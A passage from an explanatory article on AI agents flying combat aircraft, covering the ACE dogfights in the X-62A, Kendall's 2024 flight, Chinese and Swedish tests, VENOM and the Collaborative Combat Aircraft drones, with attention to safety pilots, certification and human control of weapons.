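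Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said that in the nose-to-nose fights the aircraft came "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". She almost certainly meant the speed at which they approached each other, though she did not specify. Two F-16s flying towards each other at 600 mph each would close at 1,200 mph. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the aircraft were flying at Mach 2, or twice the speed of sound. That is very unlikely, because an aircraft's turning circle grows with the square of its speed, so pilots normally dogfight below the speed of sound.

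At that closing speed, aircraft 2,000 feet apart would meet in about 1.1 seconds if neither turned, leaving a safety pilot very little time to recognise and correct a bad decision. Still, 2,000 feet was twice the minimum separation and 20 times the distance at which Heron's agent had sometimes passed its opponent in the simulator.

The safety pilots never had to use the switch that turns off the AI during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. A speaker in DARPA's video added that the agents had not violated the training rules. The first statement covers only the pilots' own switch, since the safety trips operate automatically. The second is the stronger evidence, because it means the agents followed the rules while fighting a person whose moves were not scripted.

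Most accounts, including Kohler's, count the September dogfights among the 21 test flights, which began in December 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine says instead that all 21 came before the dogfights.

### Why the dogfight was a test problem

DARPA and the Air Force announced the dogfights on 17 April 2024, seven months after they took place. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, called them "a transformational moment". Two days later Hefron and Valpiani took questions from reporters and refused to give the score. They said the purpose was to find a safe way to test AI agents in air combat.

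This answer agrees with what DARPA had said since 2019, though it may sound like a convenient way to avoid the question. Valpiani explained in *AI and Test Pilot Duke It Out in Aerial Dogfight* that dogfighting was useful because it was dangerous and difficult but also well understood, and testers could measure an AI agent against its established training rules. He hoped to apply the same methods to managing sensors, fighting beyond visual range and even delivering cargo. Gray said in DARPA's video that anyone who saw only an aircraft that could dogfight "misses the point".

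The officials' idea of trust had changed more. In 2020 DARPA planned to use sensors to measure how much the pilots aboard trusted the AI. Valpiani now said that trust in ACE meant "compliance with these well-codified norms", which depends only on how the agent flies. An agent can follow every rule and still make the pilot too nervous to stop watching it, which would defeat ACE's aim of freeing the pilot to direct other aircraft.

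Researchers studied pilots' trust mostly outside the live dogfights. Test pilots flew L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa, with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tracked gaze, workload and trust during live combat manoeuvres while the pilots worked on other tasks. A system that guided the pilots' attention improved their performance, raised their trust and reduced mental workload. The researchers only simulated the AI's control of the aircraft, so the results concern how pilots supervise an autopilot, not whether ACE's agents deserved their trust.

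The flights also did not settle how to approve such software for ordinary use. In December 2020, Roper said that the Air Force had no process for certifying AI operators. More than three years later, Valpiani said in DARPA's video that there was still no civil or military way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. The X-62A could fly without such certification because its safety trips and safety pilots did not rely on the agent being right. A combat drone can have automatic limits too, but it has no pilot aboard to take over when those limits switch off the AI.

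## What is known of who won, and how the AI has been used since

The Air Force and DARPA have not published the win-loss record of the September 2023 dogfights. At the April 2024 briefing covered by Defense One, officials said they were withholding it for "national security reasons". Hefron said the agents had "performed well". The secrecy fits badly with the officials' insistence that the purpose was safe testing, because an enemy would gain little from a score that revealed little about the agents. But officials would have reason to hide either a good score or a bad one, so the secrecy does not indicate who won.

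The best public evidence comes from 2024, when the demonstrations of AI air combat continued, according to DARPA's *ACE* page, and Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall went along for one set of dogfights.

### Kendall's "roughly an even fight"

On 2 May 2024 Kendall spent about an hour in the front seat of the X-62A while AI agents flew it against a piloted F-16. Copp, whose news agency had permission to watch, reported speeds of more than 550 miles per hour, forces of 5G and passes within 1,000 feet. The minimum separation was also 1,000 feet, so the reported distance is probably rounded.

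Kendall had a button on his control stick that started the AI, and a safety pilot sat behind him. They went through "about 10 or a dozen different situations" with three versions of the software. Six days later he told a conference in Washington that it was "roughly an even fight" against a very good pilot with "two or three thousand hours of experience" (DefenseScoop, *Air Force's Kendall*, 2024). He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot, but said the technology was "not quite ready yet".

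Sandboxx's *The Air Force's dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill* concludes from Kendall's "two or three thousand" hours that the AI was about as good as some of the country's most experienced pilots. Fighter pilots ideally fly 200 to 250 hours a year, so they take roughly 10 to 15 years to reach 2,000 to 3,000 hours. In 2014 the Air Force counted only about 300 pilots who had ever passed 3,000 hours in the F-16. But the article may overstate the AI's skill, because Kendall could easily have meant 2,000 hours, which is much less rare, and pilots spend many of their hours on things other than dogfighting.

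Kendall had an excellent view but was not a neutral observer, because he was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft and took the flight partly to show his confidence in the technology. He did not say how many of the situations were complete fights, which side started with an advantage or what counted as a kill, and the Air Force has not published the rules.

Even a published score would settle little, because there were so few fights. If all 12 situations were scored fights and each side won six, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the agent's chance of beating this pilot would run from about 21 to 79 per cent. The three versions also shared the 12 situations, so one may have been clearly better than the pilot and another clearly worse. That would fit Copp's statement that some versions were "already beating human pilots", for which she gave no scores.

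"Even" may also mean that many of the fights had no winner. In Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*, Kendall describes the AI chasing the piloted F-16 in a circle while each tried to get into position for a missile shot. Two similar aircraft can circle like this for some time without either gaining an advantage.

Still, if the human had won easily every time, Kendall could hardly have called the fight even. So by May 2024 at least one agent could probably fight an experienced pilot on roughly even terms in a real jet, under rules that nobody outside the programme has seen. Banger also had more than 2,000 hours, and he lost 5-0 in the simulator, so the AI's lead seems to have shrunk in the air. But the rules had changed too. The minimum separation ruled out the close head-on charges that had beaten Banger, and both sides now had simulated short-range missiles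 as well as guns. Kendall's account doesn't show how much of the difference came from the real aircraft and how much from the rules.

### A Chinese dogfight between small drones

Chinese military researchers reported a clearer win in a very different test. *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes work led by the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, a military research institute. The researchers submitted the paper in October 2022, two months before an AI agent first flew the X-62A.

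Their dogfight was between two small uncrewed aircraft, one flown by an onboard AI and the other by a human on the ground. According to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, the human moved first, but the AI countered and got behind the human's aircraft. The human then dived, hoping to lure the AI into crashing, but the AI waited for the human's aircraft to pull up. The human also tried a rolling scissors, a series of weaving turns meant to make a pursuer overshoot, but could not escape the AI. The team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds.

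A pilot on the ground cannot feel the aircraft turn or slow, and has to judge the fight from a distance or through a camera. The pilot's commands also have to travel over a radio link, while the AI's computer was on its own aircraft. These problems matter most in a close fight, where a pilot has to react to small changes in the opponent's path. Kendall's opponent had none of these handicaps. The newspaper also describes only one fight, which is even weaker evidence of the AI's usual performance than Kendall's dozen situations.

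The researchers said their software could fly almost any Chinese fighter because its decisions did not depend on a particular aircraft's hardware, but a fight between small drones cannot support that claim. An agent has to account for what its aircraft can do, and Hefron's team found differences from simulation even when an F-16 was imitating an F-16.

The test shows that China had taken this software out of the simulator. Yet in May 2024, more than a year after the paper appeared, Copp wrote that there was "no indication" China had found a way to do so. The Chinese team's test was similar to the small-drone stage that DARPA planned in 2019 and then skipped.

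### Finding the opponent with real sensors

In the ACE dogfights, the opponent transmitted its position to the AI. In later tests in Sweden and the United States, the aircraft had to find their targets with their own sensors.

The Swedish manufacturer Saab put Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, into a Gripen E fighter. Saab (2025) announced three flights, the first on 28 May 2025. On the third, on 3 June, Centaur flew against a real Gripen D in combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and long-range missiles. The Gripen E tracked its target with its own sensors. Saab varied the starting distance and speed, and cut off data from the command system to see how Centaur performed without it.

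Centaur flew the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to shoot, but the pilot decided whether to fire. The weapons were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). The Gripen E has only one seat, so the pilot also had to supervise the AI, a job done by a safety pilot in the X-62A.

The X-62A began a major upgrade in 2025, which *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* (Kohler) describes as preparation for more modern autonomy tests. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School fitted it with an infrared sensor pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft. AI agents used the live sensor data to steer the X-62A towards a target, and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*).

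This went beyond the ACE flights because the agent had less information than ACE's agents did. An infrared sensor gives a target's direction accurately but does not directly measure its distance. An intercept is easier than a dogfight, however, because the aircraft only has to reach a position from which it could attack, and the target may not be trying to escape. The AI flew the aircraft with a crew aboard, and the tests did not involve a decision to fire.

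Parallel flights that month tested another developer's agent and stricter safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. The next stage will add a radar, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026).

### VENOM: more than one test aircraft

All of ACE's AI dogfights depended on the X-62A, the only aircraft of its kind. VENOM, a joint programme of the Air Force and DARPA, is converting several ordinary F-16s so that AI agents can fly them too. The converted jets began flying in June 2026 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, at first to check that the new equipment worked. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an AI agent took control in the air about a month later.

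DARPA (2026) announced the AI flights on 16 July. Pilots were in the cockpit to monitor the agent and could use a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA calls this "human-on-the-loop", meaning a person watches the AI and can step in but does not approve each action. The announcement concerned AI control of the aircraft, not a dogfight or the use of weapons, so it adds no evidence on who would win.

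VENOM's conversion kit operates the flight controls and sensors of a standard F-16 without changing the jet's core software, so the Air Force can convert aircraft from its ordinary fleet. With several converted jets, engineers can test more agents and test them together, whereas the X-62A could only be one side of a fight or one member of a team.

DARPA needs the extra aircraft for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), its follow-on to ACE. AIR covers combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft, where each agent will have only partial and uncertain information about the fight. Search adds that AIR will study "concept drift", in which conditions change until what an agent learned in training no longer holds. DARPA wants human pilots to eventually command teams of uncrewed aircraft, so in AIR the AI would fly under a human's direction.

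Valpiani led the Test Pilot School during the 2023 dogfights and was managing AIR by 2026. He said that AI could help people handle the complexity of such combat, but that "many hard questions remain" about how well it would perform and how far anyone could trust it in the confusion of a modern war.

### Drones that carry missiles

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are the closest thing to Skyborg now in production, and the kind of drone that Roper thought AI could fly. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered the first production aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril. It also awarded contracts for the software that will fly the missions, according to D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*.

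The Air Force wants more than 150 of the drones before the end of the decade and has asked for $996.5 million for the programme in fiscal year 2027, plus $150 million for advance purchases (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). It aims to have at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick and Altman, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, 2026).

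Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems, supplies some of the drones' software. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several of the drones flew in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range under the control of Shield AI's Hivemind. The purchase does not mean that a descendant of Heron's dogfighting agent flew the drones. Dogfighting is also not their main purpose. Kendall said in 2024 that they could fight at close range but were better suited to finding and attacking enemy aircraft from far away.

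Anduril's YFQ-44A fired a real missile at a computer-simulated target in July 2026, and General Atomics' YFQ-42A did the same in November. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, published about the July test, the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and the decision to fire "remains exclusively with a human operator".

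In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's most important weapons programmes, said the drones could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person orders the shot and the software then carries out the steps of the launch. A pilot who approves one missile against one identified aircraft has decided to fire in the ordinary sense. But if the pilot's parameters allowed any shot that met certain conditions, the software would be making part of the decision, which the Air Force's rule appears to forbid.

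Kendall was more willing to trust the software. After his flight in the X-62A, he told Copp he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, although he also said there would always be human oversight.

On 3 December 2026 the Air Force confirmed that some of the drones had left Nevada for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Flight trackers saw two of each design land in Florida. The Air Force would not discuss its test plans with DefenseScoop but said it would "provide limited details" after the exercise.
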